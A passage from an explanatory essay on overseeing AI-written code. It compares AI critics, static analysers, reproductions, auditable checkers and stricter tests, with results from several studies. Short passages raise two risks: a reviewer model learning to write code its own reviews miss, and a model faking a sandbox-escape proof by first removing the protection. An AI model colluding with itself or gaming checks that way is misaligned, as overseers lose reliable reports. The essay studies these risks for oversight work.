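The check only tests whether the text of the path begins with `/safedir`, so the function also opens `/safedir-old/keys.txt`, which is in a different folder. CriticGPT's comment warned about folders with similar names and about symbolic links, which are entries in one folder that point to a file elsewhere. It suggested using `commonpath`, a Python function that finds the deepest folder two paths share, or a more robust method. The table shows what each check does if the `commonpath` version keeps the first line of the code above.

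| Requested path | Really inside `/safedir`? | ChatGPT's check | Check with `commonpath` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/safedir/report.txt` | Yes | Allows | Allows |
| `/safedir/../etc/passwd` | No | Refuses | Refuses |
| `/safedir-old/keys.txt` | No | Allows | Refuses |
| `/safedir/link`, which points to `/etc/passwd` | No | Allows | Allows |

The critique identified two real weaknesses, but the function it named fixes only one. To catch the link, the code has to find out where it leads before comparing the paths. The full critique also suggested that opening the file in read-only mode might create vulnerabilities, and McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the critique overstated the severity of the other issues. An overseer who knew nothing about file paths would have learned something important from the critique but could still have ended up with an unsafe function.

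A fixed rule could have caught the problem with similar names, because the faulty code has a recognisable form. It checks how a path begins without making sure that the folder's name ends in a slash. GitHub's *Partial path traversal vulnerability* describes such a rule for CodeQL, the company's static-analysis tool, but that rule is for Java, and ChatGPT wrote the code in Python.

CodeQL has a Python rule about unsafe file paths, but its documentation contains the same mistake. GitHub's *Uncontrolled data used in path expression* labels an example "GOOD" even though it checks for `/server/static/images` without a closing slash. GitHub's *CodeQL library for Python* also gives a controlled prefix as an example of what can make a path safe. The Python rule would therefore probably have accepted ChatGPT's check. *Unsanitized dynamic input in file path*, from the documentation of another analyser,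 Bearer, recommends a fix with the same gap. Launchpad's *limited path traversal bug in example code* shows that developers were already discussing this flaw in 2019, in sample code meant to teach people how to avoid path traversal attacks.

This is good evidence for AI critics. To catch the flaw with a rule, an expert had to notice it and then write a rule for each language, and even people who write security rules got it wrong. A unit test would also have caught it, but only if its author had thought to try a folder with a similar name.

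Defenders of fixed tools can reply that someone needs to notice the flaw only once. OpenRewrite's *Partial path traversal vulnerability* describes a tool that automatically finds the flawed check in Java code and replaces it with a safer one, and a Python version could do the same in every Python program with very little effort. CriticGPT's comment is only one example, and another run on the same code might have missed the problem.

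### Naming the actual error

A critic might correctly reject an answer but give the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with five datasets of long solutions to problems in medicine, surgery, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, an invented language. Experts either confirmed that a solution was correct or marked where and how it went wrong. The researchers asked models whether each solution had a flaw and, if so, what it was. Another model then judged whether the flaw named matched the one the expert had marked.

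Models that were similarly good at recognising flawed solutions were not always similarly good at naming the error. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o matched Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini fairly closely at recognising flawed solutions, but was worse at naming the error. The best model named the first error in 69% of the flawed science solutions. When the researchers also gave o3 the correct solution, it named the first error in 79% of them, so models were missing some errors that they could recognise with more information.

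People often did no better than the models. On the medical questions, the best model named the error in 80% of flawed solutions, while a single clinician did so in 34%. A group of clinicians might have done better, and the reference answers came from several experts. The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so these results probably understate what current critics can do.

The hardest test used explanations that reached the right verdict about a program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the fault in 40% of these explanations, compared with 26% for the human experts, who often disagreed with one another. An overseer is especially likely to miss such faults because the correct verdict gives no reason for suspicion.

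### Reviewers in daily use

OpenAI eventually built a critic for everyday work, the code reviewer in its coding agent, Codex. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write that CriticGPT shaped their methods but was not suitable for deployment. The Codex reviewer can search the whole codebase and run code, and in their tests this helped a GPT-5 model catch more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms. The reviewer therefore relies partly on tools, since the model chooses what to try and sees the results of running it.

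Like Dhuri, the developers deliberately gave up some recall for precision. They wanted each comment to be worth more than the trouble it causes, as measured by

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real bug would take 120 minutes to fix later, a comment takes 10 minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another 20 minutes through distraction and lost trust. The comment is then worth making if it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. A style comment that saves only 5 minutes is not worth making even if it is certain to be correct. During training, where no programmer has to read the comments, OpenAI prefers a more sensitive checker and tolerates false alarms.

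By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) a day from outside OpenAI. Within the company, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This suggests that many comments were useful, but the figure doesn't measure precision, because authors may ignore a correct comment about something minor or make a harmless change to satisfy a mistaken one.

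Trębacz's (2025) talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* gives a reason to doubt that complaints are always easy to check. Even very experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired for the evaluation found it hard to tell whether a comment on somebody else's code was correct. Trębacz sometimes thought a comment on her own code was wrong and discovered only after an hour's work that it was right. She also recommends that AI review complement static analysis instead of repeating it.

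Anthropic released a similar product in March 2026. According to *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), several agents look for bugs in parallel, try to rule out false alarms and rank what remains. The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. Some wrong findings may have gone unmarked, especially those that would have taken long to check. In one case, the product flagged a one-line change that would have broken a service's login system, and the engineer said they would not have caught it. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average, far more than running a linter. A person still has to approve the change.

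Other systems leave people out of some decisions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI agent that approves or refuses a coding agent's requests to act outside its restricted environment, decisions users previously had to make themselves. In the survey Kerner reports, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. OpenAI's reviewer and code writer also use the same underlying model, and Trębacz warns that this model could learn to write code that its own reviews do not catch.

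## The case for AI that must produce checkable evidence

An overseer has to work out whether a critic's comment is right, which took Trębacz an hour in one case. Supporters of a third position propose that a model look for errors, a fixed procedure confirm them, and the overseer read the confirmed results. They want to keep the model's wide search without having to trust its opinion. In the Fermat project, which worked roughly this way, agents could propose any argument, but only the kernel could accept a proof.

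Checkable evidence, like critiques, helps only if errors are easier to confirm than to find. A web page that crashes a browser may take weeks to find, but anyone can open it and watch the browser crash.

### Complaints with a reproduction attached

A reproduction is an input, with instructions, that makes a fault appear again on someone else's computer. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how Anthropic's researchers use one to search for security bugs:

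1. They put the software and its source code in an isolated container and ask a model to find a vulnerability, starting from one file.
2. The model reads the code and forms a guess, for example that the program might use a piece of memory after releasing it.
3. It writes an input that should trigger the fault and runs the software on it.
4. AddressSanitizer, a fixed tool that monitors how a running program uses memory, reports any forbidden access. If there is none, the model revises the guess or drops it.
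5. The model submits a bug report with the input and the steps to reproduce the fault, or reports that it found nothing.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has tried AI bug-finding with and without running the code. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Mozilla's engineers recall asking models such as GPT-4 to read risky code without running it, which produced too many false alarms to be practical on a large scale. In early 2026, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to search Firefox and attached small test cases to its reports. After seeing a few, Mozilla encouraged Anthropic to send the rest in bulk without checking each by hand. All 112 reports described real bugs, according to Carlini and colleagues. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* counts 22 of them as security vulnerabilities, 14 of high severity. Mozilla then built its own system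 for writing and running test cases. Using Claude Mythos Preview, the system found 271 security bugs for a single release.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received so many worthless AI-written reports in 2025 that they ended their bug bounty, which paid for reports, in February 2026. Lead developer Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that the junk had gone by April. Reports arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, nearly all written with AI, and 15–16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before the AI reports began.

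That 15–16% isn't comparable with Mozilla's 112 out of 112, because the Mozilla figure counts bugs of any kind, and only 20% of the reports were vulnerabilities. Stenberg also doesn't separate reports with a reproduction from those without, and the models had improved in the meantime. Still, the reproductions let Mozilla's engineers quickly establish that each bug was real. A model's own assurance is much weaker evidence. When Anthropic's latest model examined curl, the resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg, quoted in Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, found it a little amusing that the AI itself had used that word.

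In anselm and jmalcolm's (2026) *What about the price?*, two readers of the Linux news site LWN argued about Mozilla's 271 bugs. The first pointed out that nobody outside Mozilla knew how many false findings it had discarded to get them. The second replied that only verified findings matter. That is a good answer if a machine discards the false findings, because they then use computing time but no human attention.

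Linux kernel developers now require every security report to include a way to reproduce the bug. The kernel documentation's *Security bugs* states that "if an issue cannot be reproduced, it is not exploitable". In May 2026, Tarreau (2026) proposed further rules for AI-assisted reports in a patch to that documentation. Under the proposal, reporters must test the reproduction thoroughly, and maintainers should seriously doubt a report if the AI tool can't produce a working reproduction.

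Critics can attach other kinds of evidence, which settle different things:

| Evidence | What a machine can confirm | What a person still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| A crash and the input that causes it | The program fails on this input | How serious the fault is and how to fix it |
| A failing test | The result differs from the expected one | Whether the expected result is right |
| An exact quotation | The words appear in the source | Whether they support the complaint in context |

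A crash is strong evidence of a bug because hardly anyone wants a program to crash. A failing test is weaker evidence. If the shop owner deliberately lowers the free-delivery limit from 50 euros to 40, a test that expects the old limit will fail even though the new code is correct.

In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated tests meant to fail if a proposed code change contained a bug, then used fixed rules and language models to filter out misleading failures. From 22,126 tests, they reported 41 possible bugs to engineers, who confirmed eight. Four of the eight would have caused serious failures. That may justify the effort, but even after filtering, a failing test was not proof of a bug. One remedy is to have a person approve the expected result first, as the tool TiCoder does.

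### Checkers that people audit once

A reproduction settles one complaint. For errors that recur, a model can write a checker that people audit and then run unchanged on all later work. Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, built a large collection of such checkers, called SWE-CC, to test whether coding agents follow the house rules of twelve open-source projects. They worked in five steps:

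1. Claude Opus 5 read each project's instructions for contributors and extracted 1,759 separate rules, each with the sentence it came from.
2. The model sorted the rules, and the researchers kept the 823 that were mandatory and that a program could check from the agent's files or the record of its actions.
3. For each of these rules the model wrote a short program, 43 lines long on average. One part finds whatever the rule applies to, and the other decides whether it complies.
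4. The model tested each program on invented cases, typically one that follows the rule, one that breaks it and one to which it doesn't apply, and repaired the programs that failed.
5. People audited a sample.

One of the rules comes from Django, a web framework. Its developers want the summary of every commit, or saved change, to be in the past tense and end with a full stop. The full stop is easy to check. For the tense, the checker accepts a leading verb that ends in "-ed" or appears in a list of 118 irregular forms, such as "made". On 3,661 summaries written by agents, it agreed with a human reader 99.6% of the time. Dang and colleagues label 529 of their checkers "approximate" because each looks for a visible sign that the rule was followed, and they document how each can go wrong.

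The researchers validated the checkers in three ways. Claude reviewed all 823 for likely faults, though they did not count this as human validation. They also ran the checkers on their test cases, because running a program can reveal mistakes that a reader misses. Finally, two software engineers who had written none of the checkers each audited 150, without seeing the other's answers or Claude's. The engineers gave the same verdict on 94.0% of the sample and accepted an average of 87.2%, adjusted for project size.

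By this estimate, about one checker in eight does not match its rule. The auditors' disagreements mostly concerned checkers that applied a rule to too many cases. The researchers released the collection without correcting the rejected checkers. Such errors are tolerable in a benchmark, which compares averages, but an overseer would need to repair those checkers and audit the other 673 before relying on any one verdict. This would take a lot of reading, but only once.

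After the audit, the checkers need no model and grade an agent's entire run in about a fifth of a second. Dang and colleagues considered using a model as the judge but decided against it, partly because its scores might change from one grading to the next. Their checkers also withhold a verdict when evidence is missing, which avoids Dhuri's problem of broken files counting as clean.

The tested agents broke 43.1% of the rules that applied, even though most of their code worked. In the runs that fixed the assigned bug, half of the violations happened during the process, for example when an agent saved its work without running the tests first.

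### Fixed tools choose, and a model examines

A model exploring a large code change on its own may overlook a file. In OpenCodeReview, Alibaba's code-review tool, a fixed program therefore selects the files, groups them into bundles and matches them with review rules before a model agent analyses the code. InfoQ's *Alibaba Open Sources OpenCodeReview for AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) mentions built-in checks for problems such as thread safety and SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query. The overseer can inspect the selection rules and knows that the same change will always send the same files to the model, although the model's conclusions about those files may still be wrong.

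Static analysers can also select the code for a model to check. They produce many false warnings because they analyse paths through a program that can never occur, such as one that divides by zero after an earlier line has ruled zero out. A model can read the surrounding code and judge whether a warning is false because the conditions on its path could never all hold at once.

Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, tested this at the Chinese technology company Tencent. They collected 433 warnings that Tencent's reviewers had already checked, 105 real and 328 false. The best approach, which combined a model with information from static analysis, removed 94–98% of the false warnings and kept most of the real ones. Developers need 10 to 20 minutes to check a warning, so this filtering would save them more than 50 hours. The models cost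 at most 12 cents per warning. They performed worst on long stretches of code and on conditions that depend on one another.

*LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (2025) shows more clearly how filtering warnings with a model affects the number of missed bugs. Adding the filter raised precision from 68.4% to 84.3%, while recall fell only from 76.2% to 75.4%. Twelve professional developers also spent less time on each warning with the new system, 29 seconds instead of 42.

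These are good results, but the model's decision to dismiss a warning is final, so if it wrongly dismisses a warning about a real bug, the overseer may never see that bug. An obvious precaution is to keep the dismissed warnings and have people check a sample.

A model may also rely too heavily on the tool. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to decide whether C and C++ functions were vulnerable, and gave them notes from a static analyser, some of them deliberately false. When a note wrongly claimed that a necessary safety check was present, models found up to 19 percentage points fewer of the real vulnerabilities than with true notes about the same operations. False claims that a check was missing never reduced accuracy significantly, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

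Sorting warnings is therefore a fairly safe use of a model, since it already tends to question them. A tool's assurance that code is safe needs more care. Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. It worked better to verify each note in a separate call and then show the model which notes had failed. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points, but a second model's gain was only about half that and not statistically significant.

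### Turning a reviewer's worry into a crash

When a model sorts a fixed tool's warnings, the tool runs first and the model gives its opinion last. The order can also be reversed. *Following Dragons* (Luu, Pasdar and colleagues, 2026) used comments from code reviews, often only vague worries, to steer a fuzzer, a program that runs software on huge numbers of altered inputs and records crashes.

Ordinary fuzzers prioritise inputs that reach new parts of the code, so they can miss a bug that appears only when a familiar part handles an unusual number. In 2021 a reviewer of PHP, a programming language used by millions of websites, worried about large blocks of memory on the stack, a limited area that running functions share. Researchers traced the discussion to the function that sets the stack's size and added a line that made the fuzzer count each new size as progress. The fuzzer then tried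 odd settings such as "9690x-D" and crashed PHP, exposing a bug that years of ordinary fuzzing had missed.

One of the researchers first did this by hand for 37 review comments. The steered fuzzer found 31 distinct crashes in old versions of PHP, compared with seven for an ordinary fuzzer. Only two of the 31 inputs still crashed the latest version. But when the researchers moved their added lines to that version and ran the fuzzer for four months, they found 41 previously unknown bugs. PHP's maintainers confirmed all of them.

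A language model then took over the reading and annotation. It chose the same function as the researcher in only 18 of 37 cases, yet its annotations led to 47 crashes on the old versions. It had covered far more comments, and its mistakes wasted only machine time. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because the fuzzer ran on 99 versions of the code instead of 34, for 24 hours each. On the same 37 functions, the model's annotations led to 24 crashes and the researcher's to 31. On review comments from late 2025, the model's annotations led to 30 crashes, compared with 11 from an ordinary fuzzer, although only two of the 30 came from bugs that were still unknown.

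People wrote the comments in this study. An AI critic's comments could guide a fuzzer in the same way, and an overseer would then see only those that led to a crash.

### What the evidence leaves out

Some true findings can't be backed by a reproduction. One of Mozilla's published bugs let a hijacked web page send any image to Firefox's most trusted process for decoding. This doesn't cause a crash, but an attacker could combine it with a flaw in the image decoder, although no such flaw was known. Mozilla's engineers accepted the report and note that the reasoning behind it is hard to automate. Under a strict reading of the kernel developers' rule, they might have rejected it.

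A reproduction requirement also influences what people look for. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory bugs partly because these are easy to verify, so their perfect record on Firefox is weak evidence about other kinds of errors. Dang and colleagues excluded rules that depend on a reviewer's judgement, such as unwritten editorial standards. The error in the shop's function, which uses a mean instead of a median, would probably go undetected as well.

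Overseers can soften the requirement by putting complaints without a working reproduction in a separate list, marked as opinions, instead of rejecting them. They review the reproduced complaints first. This keeps findings like the image bug, but somebody has to read the second list.

Evidence can be accurate and still misleading, because the model chooses it. Suppose the shop's policy reads, "Within Germany, delivery is free on orders of 50 euros or more." A model could leave out "Within Germany" and quote the rest, and a program would confirm that the quoted words are in the policy. Dang and colleagues encountered this problem when Claude extracted rules, and they told reviewers to be especially careful with quotations that began mid-sentence, since the words just before often limited the rule. Overseers who receive evidence-only assistance face the same risk, which a fixed program can reduce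 by always showing the whole paragraph around a quotation.

Reproductions need rules too. When the model tries to break out of Firefox's sandbox, the restricted environment that runs web pages, Mozilla lets it alter the browser's code, but only the code that runs inside the sandbox. This simulates an attacker who has already taken over a page. If the model could also alter code outside the sandbox, it could "prove" a vulnerability by first removing the protection it was supposed to defeat.

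Confirmed findings also take people's time. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort. In a May 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg wrote that curl was receiving detailed and mostly credible reports more than once a day, and that he was working longer hours than ever before. By mid-June, the project had eighteen vulnerabilities waiting to be announced, according to the newsletter *Daniel's week* (Stenberg, 2026). Its maintainers then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) calls this possibly their best decision in a long while.

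## How many software bugs each kind of check finds

How much any of these arrangements helps an overseer depends on how many bugs the check finds. Researchers usually measure this by running the check on code whose bugs they know from later fixes, with nobody acting on the results. The figures therefore cover only bugs that someone eventually noticed.

### What static analysers miss

Habib and Pradel (2018), in *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?*, ran three static bug detectors on 594 known bugs in Java programs. The detectors missed 95.5% of them, according to Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), so they found about 27, with little overlap between detectors. Such low recall is unsurprising for ordinary bugs, because a program that computes the wrong thing often looks normal, as with the shop owner's function that returned a mean instead of a median.

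Security flaws should suit fixed rules better, since many follow a recognisable pattern. Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues tested five free tools in *An Empirical Study of Static Analysis Tools for Secure Code Review* (2024), using commits that had helped to introduce real vulnerabilities into C and C++ projects. They could identify the vulnerable functions in 697 of these commits. The best tool, Flawfinder, warned about something in a vulnerable function in 52% of the 697, and the five tools together did so in 78%.

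Even these figures overstate how many vulnerabilities the tools find, because a warning in the right function may be about something else. Charoenwet and colleagues read 400 of the warnings and judged 7% relevant to the actual vulnerability, 76% irrelevant and the rest somewhere in between.

The tools missed some vulnerabilities of a kind they had rules for. For example, one program could run outside code that arrived over an insecure connection. CodeQL's rules for this looked for functions from OpenSSL, a popular encryption library, but the program checked its certificates through Windows.

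Esposito, Falaschi and Falessi (2024), in *An Extensive Comparison of Static Application Security Testing Tools*, also found low recall, but high precision. The eight tools they tested missed most of the 112 types of vulnerability entirely, but the warnings they gave were usually right. Precision probably differed because the study used short artificial methods, each written to contain or avoid one particular flaw, whereas a function in a real project contains many other things that a rule might match.

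*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) examined code samples written by a GPT model, 39% of which people had judged vulnerable. CodeQL found 34% of the vulnerable samples with a precision of 67%. Semgrep, another widely used analyser, found 54% with a precision of 52%. Flagging samples at random would give a precision of about 39%, so both tools did better than chance.

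In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), Semgrep flagged 32.4% of the exploitable applications that one DeepSeek model wrote. On another set of tasks, using code from two Qwen models, 81.1–87.3% of all the programs were insecure, compared with 80.0–83.3% of those that the analysers flagged. An overseer could have found insecure programs just as well by choosing at random.

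*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) compares the analyser Semgrep with a language model on four WordPress plugins with known vulnerabilities. Semgrep, using free rules, reported 19 other issues but none of the known vulnerabilities. The language model found three of the four, but not every time, with a detection rate of at most 63%. Four vulnerabilities are too few for a general comparison, and the paper notes that Semgrep might have found more with better rules.

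### How a wrong patch passes its tests

Tests run the code, but only on inputs that someone has chosen. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark for coding agents, shows how much this matters. It has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects, and people screened each task for fairness. An agent receives a real issue, such as a bug report, and the project's code from before the developers fixed it. The agent writes a patch, and a program runs the project's existing tests along with those the developers added for their fix. If the patch passes, the task counts as solved.

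The developers wrote those tests to check one particular fix, so a different and faulty fix may get through. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, give an example from Django, the web framework. The task was to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The new method puts the password in an environment variable, which accepts only text. The official fix converts the password to text first, whereas many agents wrote the equivalent of this:

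```python
env = os.environ.copy()
if passwd:
    env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd       # official fix: str(passwd)
```

The original test used the password "secret", which is already text, so both versions passed. The agents' version fails when the password is stored as the number 12345. Yu and colleagues found 25 patches with this fault, including one from the agent that led the benchmark at the time.

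SWE-ABS is their method for writing stricter tests. It works roughly as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-5, reads the issue, the official fix and its tests, and writes more tests. It then loosens any test that seems to demand an incidental detail of the official fix, such as the exact wording of an error message.
2. A fixed program traces which nearby lines affect the changed lines or depend on them. If no test runs some of these lines, the model writes tests that do.
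3. The model writes altered versions of the official fix that still pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each version is really wrong or just a different correct solution.
4. If a wrong version passes the new tests, the model adds a test to catch it. If a correct version fails, the model loosens the test responsible.

Yu and colleagues applied the new tests to 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones, all from the benchmark's top 30 agents at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) counted the published results for all 39 agents and found 2,682 rejections out of 14,446 patches, or 18.6%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

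Yu and colleagues read 100 of the rejected patches. They attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but not the less common ones. A linter would probably have found nothing wrong with most of these.

The experiment also shows the limits of a popular measure of test quality, the share of lines that the tests run. A test can run a faulty line without checking the result that the fault affects. The first batch of new tests rejected at least one passing patch in 190 tasks. Adding tests for lines that had not been run raised that number only to 198, but adding tests aimed at the deliberately wrong versions raised it to 251.

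Harder tasks don't necessarily come with better tests. On a sample from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that covers several programming languages, the stricter tests lowered agents' scores by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

### Tests that demand too much

A stricter test can also reject a good patch. SWE-ABS starts from the official fix, so its tests may require behaviour that the fix happens to include but nobody asked for. The password example is debatable because the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention non-text passwords.

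Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 whose new tests depended on details of the official fix. They revised or removed these tests before calculating the results above. Leaving out the 53 tasks would reduce the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683.

They describe 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this is the share of tasks with a problematic test, not the share of good patches that the tests reject. The two shares can differ because one over-strict test might reject twenty good patches or none.

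The original tests can have the same problem. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes a review in which at least six experienced engineers examined each of 138 Verified tasks. They found tests tied to a particular implementation, and requirements that weren't in the issue. The reviewers had chosen tasks on which models gave inconsistent results, so the findings don't show how common these faults are in the whole benchmark.

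SWE-ABS also still had over-strict tests after the repairs. Shen and colleagues rechecked 60 Django patches that the repaired tests had rejected, and reclassified eight as correct. In seven cases the test checked an implementation detail, such as the name of a helper function, and in the eighth the test was broken. They also found three wrong patches among 30 that had passed the stricter tests.

18.6% is a rough estimate of how often wrong patches pass ordinary tests. It may be too high because some tests are too strict, or too low because even the stricter tests miss some errors. SWE-ABS also needs a correct solution to start from, which an overseer reviewing new code doesn't have.

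### What AI reviewers find in real changes

An AI reviewer can work without an official fix. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how many real bugs such reviewers find. A "lights-off" software project is one in which AI writes and reviews the code with little or no human supervision. The paper's benchmark, CRBugBench, has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two private code collections at one large company.

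Each task is a past code change that contained a bug. In about half the open-source tasks, a human reviewer caught the bug before the change was accepted. In the rest, someone reported and fixed it later. For these later fixes, the researchers found the change responsible by tracing the repaired lines back to the last change to those lines. This method is error-prone, so they filtered the results with language models and then checked a sample of 40 by hand. They judged 37 to be real bugs that a reviewer could have detected.

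The AI reviewer receives the project's code, the change and its description. Its internet access is restricted, and it isn't told that there is a bug. It writes a list of comments in order of severity, and three language models vote on whether any of the first five describes the known bug.

Claude Opus 5 did best, finding 71.9% of the bugs in the open-source tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, which is about five months older, found 47.7%. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. A review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes.

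These percentages measure only recall. Opus 5 made about six comments per review, but the benchmark scores only whether one of them matched the known bug. The others could be useful findings or false alarms.

This also complicates the comparison between the two models, because Opus 4.6 made only about two comments per review. If only the first comment counts, the published results average about 42% for Opus 5 and 36% for Opus 4.6. Most of the improvement therefore came from later comments. These are still useful to an overseer who reads all five, but the overseer would need to know how many of the extra comments are wrong.

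Results were much worse on the company's private code, by up to 25.5%. Yang and colleagues suggest several reasons. The private codebases average more than 100,000 source files, compared with about 3,000 for the open-source projects, and the models cannot have seen the private code in training. Only 22.8% of the private bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% of the open-source ones. Finding the rest required knowledge of other files, of the project or of what happens when the program runs. This difference in visibility explained about a fifth of the gap in results.

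When AI reviewers missed a bug, they had usually opened the file that contained it. The agents that Yang and colleagues analysed opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of reviews and commented on that file in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent most of their time reading and searching, and ran code in only about 8% of their steps.

The models also relied on the author's explanations of the code. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a code comment and the change's description both described what a condition was supposed to do. The condition did something else, but every model accepted it. A test of the intended behaviour would have failed regardless of the comment.

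The reviewers did better on severe bugs than on minor ones. They did worse on large changes and on changes that mixed several kinds of file, so an overseer who asks for smaller changes would probably get better AI reviews too.

### Patches that have already passed

Shen and colleagues measured how often AI reviewers accept wrong code and, unlike CRBugBench, how often they reject correct code. They used agent-written Django patches that had all passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. After rechecking the labels, they counted 55 of the 90 patches as wrong and 35 as correct. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before answering. The models could read the project's code and write and run their own tests, but could not see the official fix or the stricter tests.

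| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 | 2 | 4.4 cents |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 26 | 2 | 9.5 cents |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 25 | 2 | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 | 2 | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 33 | 3 | 2.7 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 27 | 3 | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 | 2 | 0.2 cents |
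| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 35 | 7 | 0.4 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 28 | 4 | 0.8 cents |

The reviewers accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches in every setting. More effort helped, although for Opus nearly all the benefit came from moving from low to medium effort. The reviewers rarely rejected correct patches.

The reviewers may have had good reason to accept many of the wrong patches they accepted. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the issue may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks, and it clearly does for only six. The reviewers accepted those six patches in 17 of 54 reviews, which is much better than their overall record, but the sample is very small. After the results were known, a single language model, Opus 5.5, judged what each issue required, and no person checked its judgements.

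If the 32 patches are in fact acceptable, then by the published counts the reviewers caught 51% of wrong patches instead of 41%, but also rejected 21% of good patches instead of 9%.

In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer's written feedback described the defect that made it wrong. The reviewer may have decided that the defect fell outside the issue the patch was meant to fix. An overseer who saw only "pass" would miss this information, so the feedback on accepted patches is worth reading too.

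Familiarity with the official fixes didn't seem to help Opus catch wrong patches. Given only the text of the issues, it could reproduce about two-thirds of the fix lines that it couldn't have copied from that text, presumably because it had seen them in training. But at high effort it accepted 57% of the wrong patches for issues whose fix it had fully memorized, and 31% for issues whose fix it had partly memorized. It may have accepted patches because they resembled the memorized fix, or the issues with fully memorized fixes may have been harder.

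Shen develops Trust My Bot, a product in which an AI model reviews each code change before it goes ahead, and Zhang is also a member of the project. The authors therefore have a commercial interest in the subject, though the results do little to promote such reviews. Opus 5.5, one of the models tested, also computed the statistics and drafted the paper. The team registered its plan for the Opus experiment in advance, but the Sonnet and Haiku results are exploratory. All the patches came from one project.

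### What a rejection is worth

Over half the patches in this experiment were wrong, far more than an overseer would normally see. Shen and colleagues report that the stricter tests reject 16.7% of Django patches that pass the original ones. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, applies the reviewers' pooled results to 1,000 patches, of which 16.7% are wrong.

Across the nine settings, the reviewers rejected wrong patches in 205 of 495 reviews (41.4%) and correct patches in 27 of 315 (8.6%). These counts treat 15 reviews with an unreadable verdict as rejections. Of the 1,000 patches, 167 are wrong and 833 are correct, so the reviewers would

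- reject about 69 wrong patches (41.4% of 167),
- reject about 71 correct patches (8.6% of 833),
- accept about 98 wrong patches, and
- accept about 762 correct patches.

The reviewer rejects 140 patches, about half of them mistakenly, and accepts 860, of which about 11% are still wrong. Without the reviewer, 16.7% of accepted patches would have been wrong. The review therefore helps, but an overseer shouldn't discard every rejected patch or assume the accepted ones are correct.

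As with any check, the results depend on the base rate:

| Wrong patches per 1,000 | Share of rejections that are mistaken | Share of accepted patches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 3% |
| 167 | 51% | 11% |
| 500 | 17% | 39% |

If some of the stricter tests require too much, the true base rate may be below 167, and more than half of the rejections would be mistaken.

Pooling also mixes good settings with poor ones. With Opus at high effort, about a third of the rejected patches would be correct and about 9% of the accepted patches would be wrong.

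Some rejections of correct patches may still be useful. In 18 of the 27, the reviewer pointed out a real defect that is also in the official fix. Django's developers accepted that fix, but an overseer might still want to know about the defect. Nearly all the rejections also included a concrete input and its result, or a command the reviewer had run, which should make them easier to check.

### Bugs that only one kind of check finds

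None of these studies ran analysers, tests and AI reviewers on the same set of bugs, so the exact number of bugs that only one of them would find is unknown. The results suggest where each has an advantage.

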